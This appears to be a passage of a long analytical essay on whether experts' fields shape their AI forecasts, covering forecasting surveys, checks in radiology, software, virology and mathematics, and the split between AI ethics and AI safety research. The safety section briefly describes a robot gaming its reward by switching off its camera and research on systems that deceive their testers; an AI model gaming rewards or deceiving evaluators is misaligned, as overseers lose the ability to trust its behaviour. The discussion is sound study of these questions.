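The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar institutions), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They considered three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
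- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people can today, but not how widely it is used. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and AI specialists gave it 16%. Their averages for the slow and moderate scenarios also differed by no more than two percentage points, so these economists were no more sceptical about the technology than the AI specialists were.

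The table gives each group's median forecasts for the United States. The first figure in each cell is the overall forecast, and the second assumes the rapid scenario. Growth is the annual average over the five years before the date shown. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
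|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

All the groups expected growth up to 2030 to stay close to its recent average of 2.4%. Economists most often explained this by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Even in the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast for 2050 was below the 4% average of the American post-war boom, and no group came near the 30% a year discussed in some of the literature on explosive growth.

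Economists and AI specialists differ most in their forecasts of growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario, and comparing medians captures only part of the difference. The middle half of economists gave forecasts from 3.0% to 4.5%, while the middle half of AI specialists ranged from 3.1% to 10%. The more cautious members of both groups therefore had similar expectations, but a quarter of AI specialists expected growth of at least 10% a year, fast enough to double the economy in about seven years. Few economists did. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with those within them. That describes the overall forecasts well, but a person's field seems to affect how likely they are to expect an extreme outcome.

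In the rapid scenario, AI specialists expected faster growth than economists did but worse outcomes for workers and the typical household. They forecast unemployment of 8% in 2050 and a median household income of $95,000 after inflation, compared with the economists' 6% and $100,000.

The groups differed more about policy than about growth. 14% of economists wanted the government to guarantee a job to every adult who asks for one, compared with 35% of AI specialists and 57% of the public. Economists expected this policy to raise labour-force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey, so they must have opposed it for reasons other than its effect on participation. Their training may have taught them to look for such a programme's hidden costs, though people who distrust large government programmes may also be more likely to become economists.

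### How much of the variation is between groups

As with the two fields that put the risk of an AI disaster at 10% and 20% on average, a gap between groups can reveal little about their members. The calculation behind that example divides the variance of the forecasts into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|G)] + Var(E[Y|G])

Here Y is a forecast and G is the forecaster's group. The first term is the average variance within groups, and the second is the variance of the group averages. The formula follows because each forecast's difference from the overall average equals its difference from its group's average plus that group average's difference from the overall average. Squaring this sum gives the square of each difference plus twice their product. The product averages to zero because forecasts above and below their group's average cancel out, leaving the two terms in the formula.

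Suppose two groups of equal size forecast economic growth. Their average forecasts are 2.5% and 3.5%, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.5 percentage points. The variance within groups is 1.5², or 2.25. Each group's average is half a point from the overall average of 3%, so the variance between groups is 0.5², or 0.25. Group membership therefore accounts for 0.25 of the total variance of 2.5, or 10%. If the forecasts in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the more optimistic group will give a higher forecast than a randomly chosen member of the other group only about 68% of the time.

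Karger and colleagues do not report what share of the variance lies between professions, but it can be estimated from their published standard deviations. For growth in 2050, the standard deviation was 2.17 points among economists, 2.29 among AI specialists and 2.24 in the two groups combined. Weighted by group size, the variance within groups averages about 4.92, and the combined variance is 5.03, so the difference between the professions accounts for about 2% of the total. The same calculation gives about 2% for participation in 2050 and almost nothing for growth in 2030.

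These totals include each person's uncertainty about their own forecast. Without it, differences between the professions would account for more of the disagreement about growth in 2050, perhaps 5% to 10%. Two features of the study may also have made the groups look more alike than they are. The calculation cut off growth above 10%, which removed some of the AI specialists' highest forecasts. All participants saw the same historical charts, and Karger and colleagues suspect that they relied on them too much.

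### Disagreement about AI's arrival and about its effects

Karger and colleagues divided the variance in a different way, to find out whether people disagreed about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one. Imagine picking a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then one outcome from the range that forecaster considers possible. The result can vary for four reasons, whose shares for 2050 were:

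| Source of variation | Economists, growth | Economists, participation | AI specialists, growth | AI specialists, participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 75.3% | 56.7% | 65.1% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 19.4% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 61.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 5.0% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
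| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Economists and AI specialists both disagreed among themselves far more about the effects of a given level of AI capability than about which level AI would reach. This contradicts Cunningham's conclusion. AI specialists disagreed with each other about AI's effects on employment even more than economists did.

The last row is small partly because economists expected the rapid scenario to change growth only a little. The published shares imply that they expected it to raise growth in 2050 by about 1.4 percentage points on average. Even if half of them had been certain of the rapid scenario and half had ruled it out, the resulting variance would have been only about 0.5, roughly a tenth of the total. Someone who accepts the models of explosive growth would expect such AI to have a much larger effect. Cunningham could therefore still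 be right about the public argument, which includes people with more extreme expectations.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were imprecise. Two people who imagined "rapid" progress might have had different AI systems in mind, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios causes a similar problem, since people who disagreed about which was more likely would also seem to disagree about AI's effects. But economists' median growth forecasts for 2050 differed by only 0.8 points between these two scenarios, so this second problem could account for at most about 3 of the 19.4 percentage points in the second row, too little to change the conclusion.

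### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A second project by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), covers more fields and surveys the same people every month. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. The 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Topics include AI's electricity use, its role in drug discovery and its results on mathematics tests, and participants can earn prizes for accuracy.

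Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, although they consider their result similar to chance. The excess is weak evidence of real differences, because the same people answered many related questions and one unusual group could have affected several comparisons.

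The groups were too small for the panel to detect minor differences between fields. With about 70 people in each of two groups, a study will usually detect a gap of half a standard deviation but will often miss a smaller one. Even a gap of half a standard deviation between two equal groups, however, accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The panel may well have missed real differences, but probably none large enough to make a person's field a good guide to their forecast.

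Superforecasters differed from experts more often than the expert groups differed from each other. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% of the forecasts and more on 4%, with no statistically significant difference on the rest. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%.

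In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the economic questions. If AI progress was rapid, the median economist expected growth of 4% in 2050, compared with 5.5% for computer scientists and 6% for specialists from companies and think tanks. The gap between economists and AI specialists in Karger and colleagues' main survey therefore appeared in a second sample too, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some computer scientists also gave extreme answers about work. A quarter of them expected labour-force participation of 30% or less, while the equivalent cutoff for economists was 47%.

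Panel members estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute first described this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

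Similar forecasts can also rest on different reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from late 2025, reports that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions, but their written explanations differed much more. Some attributed the high value of AI companies and the rush to build data centres to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to increase those companies' revenues without requiring more staff. Training could affect how experts reason about AI even where their forecasts are similar, and comparing medians would not detect this.

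### The panel's surveys in 2026

By spring 2026, some members of the panel had answered a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart. They used a scale on which 7 is the most important technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. The two groups may have converged because they had disagreed partly over what they knew and had since seen the same news, or because the institute shows participants each other's results.

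The next survey, conducted in May and June 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters put the chance at 70%, and the public put it at 35%. Superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction in the 2022 tournament, so their doubts seem to concern the most extreme outcomes rather than harm from AI in general.

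The survey also asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The institute's summary does not compare experts by field, such as economists with computer scientists. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the next survey, does not either. In that survey, the median expert expected rapid progress to bring growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The evidence that fields largely agree therefore comes from questions about capabilities, adoption and the economy, and the agreement may not extend to catastrophe.

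### People who already follow AI

Both studies probably attracted people who were already interested in AI and who may be unusual in their fields. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121, or about 2.5%. Few people would spend eight hours on forecasts about AI unless the subject interested them. Only two of the economists who took part were on the study's list of especially well-known economists, and the participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, but nobody could adjust for interest in AI without knowing how interested the people who declined were.

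In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 28% of participating experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of participants, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that correcting for both imbalances made no meaningful difference to the results. But the panel has no separate groups for linguists, philosophers or sociologists, so it cannot show whether these fields would agree with the four it includes.

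The objection is weaker than it first appears for the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey, because they recruited 43 of the 69 as specialists in economic growth and technological change and only 24 as specialists in the economics of AI. Still, if people from different fields who follow AI read the same reports and talk to each other, their views may converge whatever their training, while economists who don't follow AI might disagree sharply with computer scientists.

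Official and commercial growth forecasts give some idea of what other economists think. Karger and colleagues collected nine for 2025 to 2029, and eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, below the median of 2.5% among the economists they surveyed. For the late 2040s, they found two forecasts, 1.3% and 1.6%, while the surveyed economists again forecast 2.5% and the AI specialists 3.0%. The comparison is rough, because institutions make such forecasts for purposes like budget planning and may deliberately leave out speculative changes. But it suggests that economists willing to spend a day thinking about AI could be closer to AI specialists than to the rest of their profession.

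## Forecasts of AI capability checked against outcomes in medicine, software, biology and mathematics

Some older forecasts about AI can already be checked against outcomes, while it will be decades before anyone knows whether economists or AI specialists made the better forecasts of growth in 2050. AI researchers know how the systems work and how quickly they are improving, while radiologists and virologists know what their own work involves. Either kind of knowledge could be more useful for predicting what AI will do in a field, and the older forecasts offer a way to compare them.

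### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Fortune*, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that the computer scientists Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were also on stage and raised no objection. The argument seemed compelling at the time because neural networks had just made great progress in recognising images.

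Radiology has grown since then. The Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to rise by another 26% over 30 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives their average salary in 2025 as $571,000. High pay alone would be weak evidence of demand, since radiologists could also be scarce because students took Hinton's advice. But the Mayo Clinic is unlikely to have added about 140 radiologists if it had found a substitute for them.

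The Mayo Clinic's radiologists do use AI. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, describes one who helped to develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on every kidney image. A saving like that can coexist with a growing profession, because reading images is only part of the job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. If reading takes up a share s of their time and AI cuts the time spent on it by a share c, then:

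patients per radiologist = 1 / (1 − s × c), compared with 1 before

Suppose reading scans takes half of a radiologist's time and AI cuts that time by 40%. The same staff can then handle 25% more scans, and if doctors order that many more, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. Even if AI did all the reading, a hospital with the same number of scans would still need half its radiologists.

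Hinton has accepted part of the criticism. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. In an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said his forecast had been that radiologists would no longer be reading scans after about five years. Even this narrower forecast failed, since radiologists still read scans.

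Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which needed much stronger assumptions. A radiology resident who replied to Hinton in The New Republic in 2024 had been a third-year college student when Hinton spoke and was still in training eight years later. The students Hinton wanted to turn away would have started work at about the end of his ten-year limit, then practised for decades. Turning them away made sense only if AI would read scans better than people, hospitals would trust it to work alone, and radiologists would have little else to do.

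The forecast was controversial among radiologists, and those who rejected it were right. But this is only modest evidence that they judged AI well. Most professions survive any given decade, so a radiologist who had never heard of neural networks could have been right just by expecting little to change.

### Software

Hinton was judging somebody else's profession, but machine-learning researchers write software themselves, so they should find it easier to forecast how much AI helps programmers. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers working on large public software projects that they had known for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, and the researchers randomly decided whether the developer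 could use AI for each one. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Because they had described the tasks before the random assignment, AI could not change which work the researchers timed.

The measure was the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. Becker and colleagues also adjusted for task difficulty, since the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. They collected forecasts from economists and machine-learning experts, who had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy.

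| Source | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

AI made the developers slower. The two groups of experts came from very different disciplines, but their forecasts were one percentage point apart and nearly 60 points from the result. The developers' forecasts were closer, but they also expected AI to make them faster, and they still thought it had after using the tools. They knew their own work, since their predictions of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged AI's effect on it. This is a reason for caution about the Mayo radiologist's figure of 15 to 30 minutes too.

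Earlier experiments had found that AI saved programmers 21% and 56% of their time. The experts' forecasts lie midway between these figures, perhaps because the experts relied on published research. The programmers in those experiments did self-contained exercises, whereas the average project in METR's trial was ten years old and had over a million lines of code, strict standards and many unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and used some of the time they saved to write instructions, wait for results and check them. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible causes of the slowdown, including the developers' familiarity with the code, but they warn that the trial was too small to establish any one of them. They also thought AI might help more on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could reverse the result.

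*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second METR trial, begun in August 2025, as an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. Among ten developers from the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among 47 new developers the estimated reduction was 4%, and the interval again included no effect. Some developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR (2026) therefore thinks the true reduction was probably larger, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how large. The machine-learning experts' forecast of a 38% reduction was far off in early 2025, but less than a year later the second trial could not rule it out for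 the original developers.

Surveys can reach people who refuse to take part in such trials, but their answers are less reliable than trial results. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial, but says they may have overreacted to it or do work where AI helps less. If METR is right, shared knowledge of one result led these colleagues to judge AI differently from other technical workers.

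METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. It reports that people speeding up a training script with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The study covered only one task and does not show how either group would have done without AI. But if a change of model can nearly double the speed of work, even a careful measurement of AI's effect on productivity soon goes out of date.

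### Virology

Forecasters expected too much of AI in radiology and software but too little in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how certain AI capabilities would change that chance. One of these capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses.

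Both the experts and the superforecasters overestimated by years how long a model would take to match the team. A model had already done so by the time the institute published the study. In 2025 the leading model also outscored 94% of individual expert virologists on the test.

This mistake affected the estimates of risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, including this one. A person who gave both answers could not have thought the capabilities more than 20% likely to arrive in time to matter, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. The medians may come from different people, so the 20% is only a rough guide. Still, the low overall estimate depended on an expectation of slow progress in AI, a subject outside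 the biologists' expertise.

An expert who learned that a model had matched the virologists could decide that the test measures less than they had assumed, rather than raise their estimate fivefold. Some researchers might do the same after AI systems solved the ARC puzzles. There is a good case for this, because someone who can get correct written advice may still lack the skill, equipment and materials to act on it. But an expert who decided this only after the model had passed would be changing the standard to fit the result.

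The forecasters probably went wrong by assuming that questions that are hard for people without years of laboratory experience would also be hard for a model. Virologists' knowledge of how much experience the questions take may have misled them, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because superforecasters without that experience made the same mistake. In the institute's 2022 tournament, both types of forecaster had also underestimated AI's progress.

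### Mathematics

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025, when Murphy and colleagues asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, another by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance. A quarter of the panel put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

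It happened about a year later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can become infinitely fast at some point. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can, and another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents built on a method that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed without AI.

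A 60% forecast of something that then happens is not a mistake, but the experts would have been surprised by the date. If the chance is the same every year, someone who gives a probability p for a period of 15 years must give the first year a probability of:

1 − (1 − p)^(1/15)

For p = 60%, this first-year chance is about 6%. It is about 10% for someone who answered 81% and 2% for someone who answered 30%. Anyone who expected AI to improve steadily would have given a lower chance for the first year, because most of the chance would have come later.

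Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, followed on 20 November with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's models in 17.4 million lines of Lean. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm the next day that every step was valid. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. That rule predicts about 78,630 primes up to one million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis limits such errors to roughly the square root of the number one counts up to.

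Mathematicians had been revising their opinions of AI for more than a year. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known as a sceptic, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote a review of the arguments for explosive economic growth. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered odds of 3 to 1, which made sense only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding. After AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad later that year, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. *Daniel Litt on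 AI and Math* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose the bet.

Others changed their minds after trying the tools. In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues gave Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Few mathematicians had expected such fast progress, and some who had dismissed the tools began to use them. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers describes "a fairly large revision" of his views in May, after the model produced doctoral-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical help from him.

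Even people who followed the field closely underestimated what AI would do within months. In July, Kevin Buzzard, who promotes Lean among mathematicians, told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible nonsense. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proven share of cases that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. The proof came three months later, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

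Buzzard had identified a real weakness, and *Fortune* noted that his own work on Lean might remove it. A computer checking Lean code rejects any step that doesn't follow, including filler, so a model can keep trying until the step is right. Litt had listed unclear rewards among the obstacles to AI doing research, and a formal proof provides an unusually clear reward. Both seem to have understood what made research difficult for AI, but not how soon developers would find a way around it. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers argued around September that most of AI's successes were examples and counterexamples, which suit machines. The Navier–Stokes solution fits that description, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not, because it had to exclude every possible exception.

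Not all mathematicians were too cautious. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, predicted in 2023 that AI could be a reliable co-author of mathematical research by 2026, and The Decoder judges that he was right. AI researchers also sometimes underestimated progress. Hilton, who works on AI, expected systems better than any mathematician in the late 2020s or early 2030s, but wrote about a year later that this forecast had, if anything, been too slow.

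Some mathematicians now object to the way AI produces results. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complains that no human understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The complaint about certainty is weak. Aaronson, a computer scientist, acknowledges in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has had bugs, but notes that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several without one had failed. The complaint about understanding is stronger. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas themselves, which could take years.

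The statement is also boundary work, since it excludes proof without understanding and accountability from mathematics. Like Tyndall's descriptions of science, it can serve a professional interest and still be accurate. Mathematicians do more than prove theorems, just as radiologists do more than read scans. A forecaster who concluded from the Riemann proof that nobody should train mathematicians would be relying on Hinton's assumption. The comparison with radiologists may not hold for long. Hilton considers a future, perhaps within a decade, in which AI is also far better than people at building and explaining theories.

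### Errors about jobs and errors about the pace of AI

Hinton mainly misunderstood what radiologists do, because he judged the job by the task that neural networks were good at. Litt, Buzzard and the biologists misjudged how quickly AI would improve. These cases suggest that AI researchers misjudge what other people's jobs involve, while specialists in other fields misjudge how quickly AI improves.

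Software does not fit the rule, because economists and the developers themselves overestimated AI's usefulness, as the machine-learning experts did. The virology and mathematics cases fit only in part, because superforecasters were as slow as biologists to expect progress, and computer scientists on the expert panel gave much the same forecasts as everyone else. Radiology is the only case in which an AI researcher and a profession clearly disagreed, and it involved just one researcher, although two eminent colleagues on the stage did not challenge his remark.

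The type of question predicts the direction of the error better than the forecaster's field does. Hinton and METR's forecasters predicted what AI would do in hospitals and old software projects, and they expected too much. The virology and mathematics forecasts were about test questions and proofs, which have a clear standard of success, and people from every field expected too little. AI developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but a hospital department has to fit the model into work that includes unwritten knowledge, legal responsibility and patients who want to talk to a doctor.

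Four cases cannot establish this explanation either. They are famous, and forecasts usually become famous by being badly wrong. Journalists marked the ninth anniversary of Hinton's remark because radiology was thriving. If hospitals had stopped hiring radiologists in 2021, people would have cited the case as evidence that AI researchers had foresight and doctors were complacent. Nobody has counted the less prominent forecasts that turned out to be accurate, so we can use these cases to study how experts go wrong, but not to estimate how often they do. The cases are also not fully independent, since the surprises in virology and mathematics both happened because language models rapidly got better at reasoning. How accurate a forecast looks also depends on its deadline. The machine-learning experts' forecast for software would have looked better a year later, and Hinton still thinks that he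 was wrong only about the date.

A fairer comparison would ask radiologists and machine-learning researchers the same questions before anyone knew the answers. Each group could forecast how accurately AI will read a fixed set of scans in 2030 and how many radiologists American hospitals will employ that year. If expertise matters more than the type of question, the researchers should do better on the first question and the radiologists on the second. If the type of question matters more, both groups should underestimate AI's accuracy on the scans and overestimate its effect on hiring.

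## The division between AI ethics and AI safety research

Unlike the forecasters described so far, who answered the same questions, researchers in AI ethics and AI safety usually ask different ones. An ethics researcher might investigate whether a hiring program rejects qualified women, while a safety researcher might investigate whether a future system could deceive the people who test it. Both fields include many computer scientists, so the division between them is a good test of how far discipline explains an expert's view of AI's risks.

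### Origins, venues and funders

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces both communities, in roughly their present form, to the mid-2010s. AI ethics drew on much older research into technology and society, and grew as companies and governments began using algorithms that did visible harm. In 2018, for example, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The community's two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), began the same year. They attract computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

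AI safety began largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces it to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised what became the field's standard example, a highly capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would turn everything it could reach, including people, into paperclips, because nothing in its goal would make it stop. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers recast such worries as practical problems. One was how to stop a system from cheating to earn its reward. For example, a cleaning robot that got points for seeing no dirt might switch off its camera.

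AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences, on laboratories' websites and on forums such as LessWrong. Many learn the subject through short programmes like MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. Slow publication is one reason for avoiding journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time for people who expect superhuman AI within a few years.

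Donors with ties to effective altruism fund much of AI safety research. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for highly advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the magazine's criticism of the community more credible. AI ethics relies more on universities and general charitable foundations. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded in 2021, opened with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. AI companies employ researchers in both fields.

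Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers, all from FAccT and AIES, with 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, especially bias in automated decisions, and the safety papers with badly specified systems and people's inability to monitor what a system is doing. To address these problems, ethics researchers often involve the affected people in designing a system, which safety researchers almost never do. Some safety researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method missing from the ethics papers.

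Ethics researchers want AI decisions explained so that people can challenge them after a system has failed them, while safety researchers want explanations to help prevent the failure. One of the two authors classified every paper from its title and abstract alone, so the comparison is better evidence of broad themes than of exact proportions.

### The case each side makes

Safety researchers start from the fact that some mistakes are irreversible. Society usually makes technology safe by learning from accidents, but it could not learn from an accident that caused human extinction. If advanced AI could cause extinction, researchers must find ways to control such systems before anyone builds them. Even a small probability of extinction would justify a large effort to prevent it, particularly for people who also count the loss of future generations.

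Ethics researchers begin with people AI has already harmed, such as job or benefit applicants rejected by a faulty program. These harms fall mostly on groups that were already treated badly, because the systems learn from records of that treatment. A program can also do exactly what its owner wants and still be unjust, so better control over AI would not help people who have no influence over its owners.

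AI ethics and AI safety researchers each have a standard complaint about the other side. Ethics researchers argue that money, talent and public attention are limited, so concern about speculative disasters takes them away from people who need help now. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. The complaint about ethics research, which they call the scoping argument, is that engineers cannot easily turn a demand for justice into a change in how they train a model.

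The distraction argument depends on where the money and attention would otherwise have gone. A donor who cares only about extinction might never have paid for research on hiring software, but a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. The scoping argument assumes that the remedy has to be a change to the model. A city can ban facial recognition without a mathematical definition of justice, though a company needs one to make its face-recognition program fairer.

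### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the division by studying who writes papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model then discarded papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper received a score:

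score = safety terms matched / all safety and ethics terms matched

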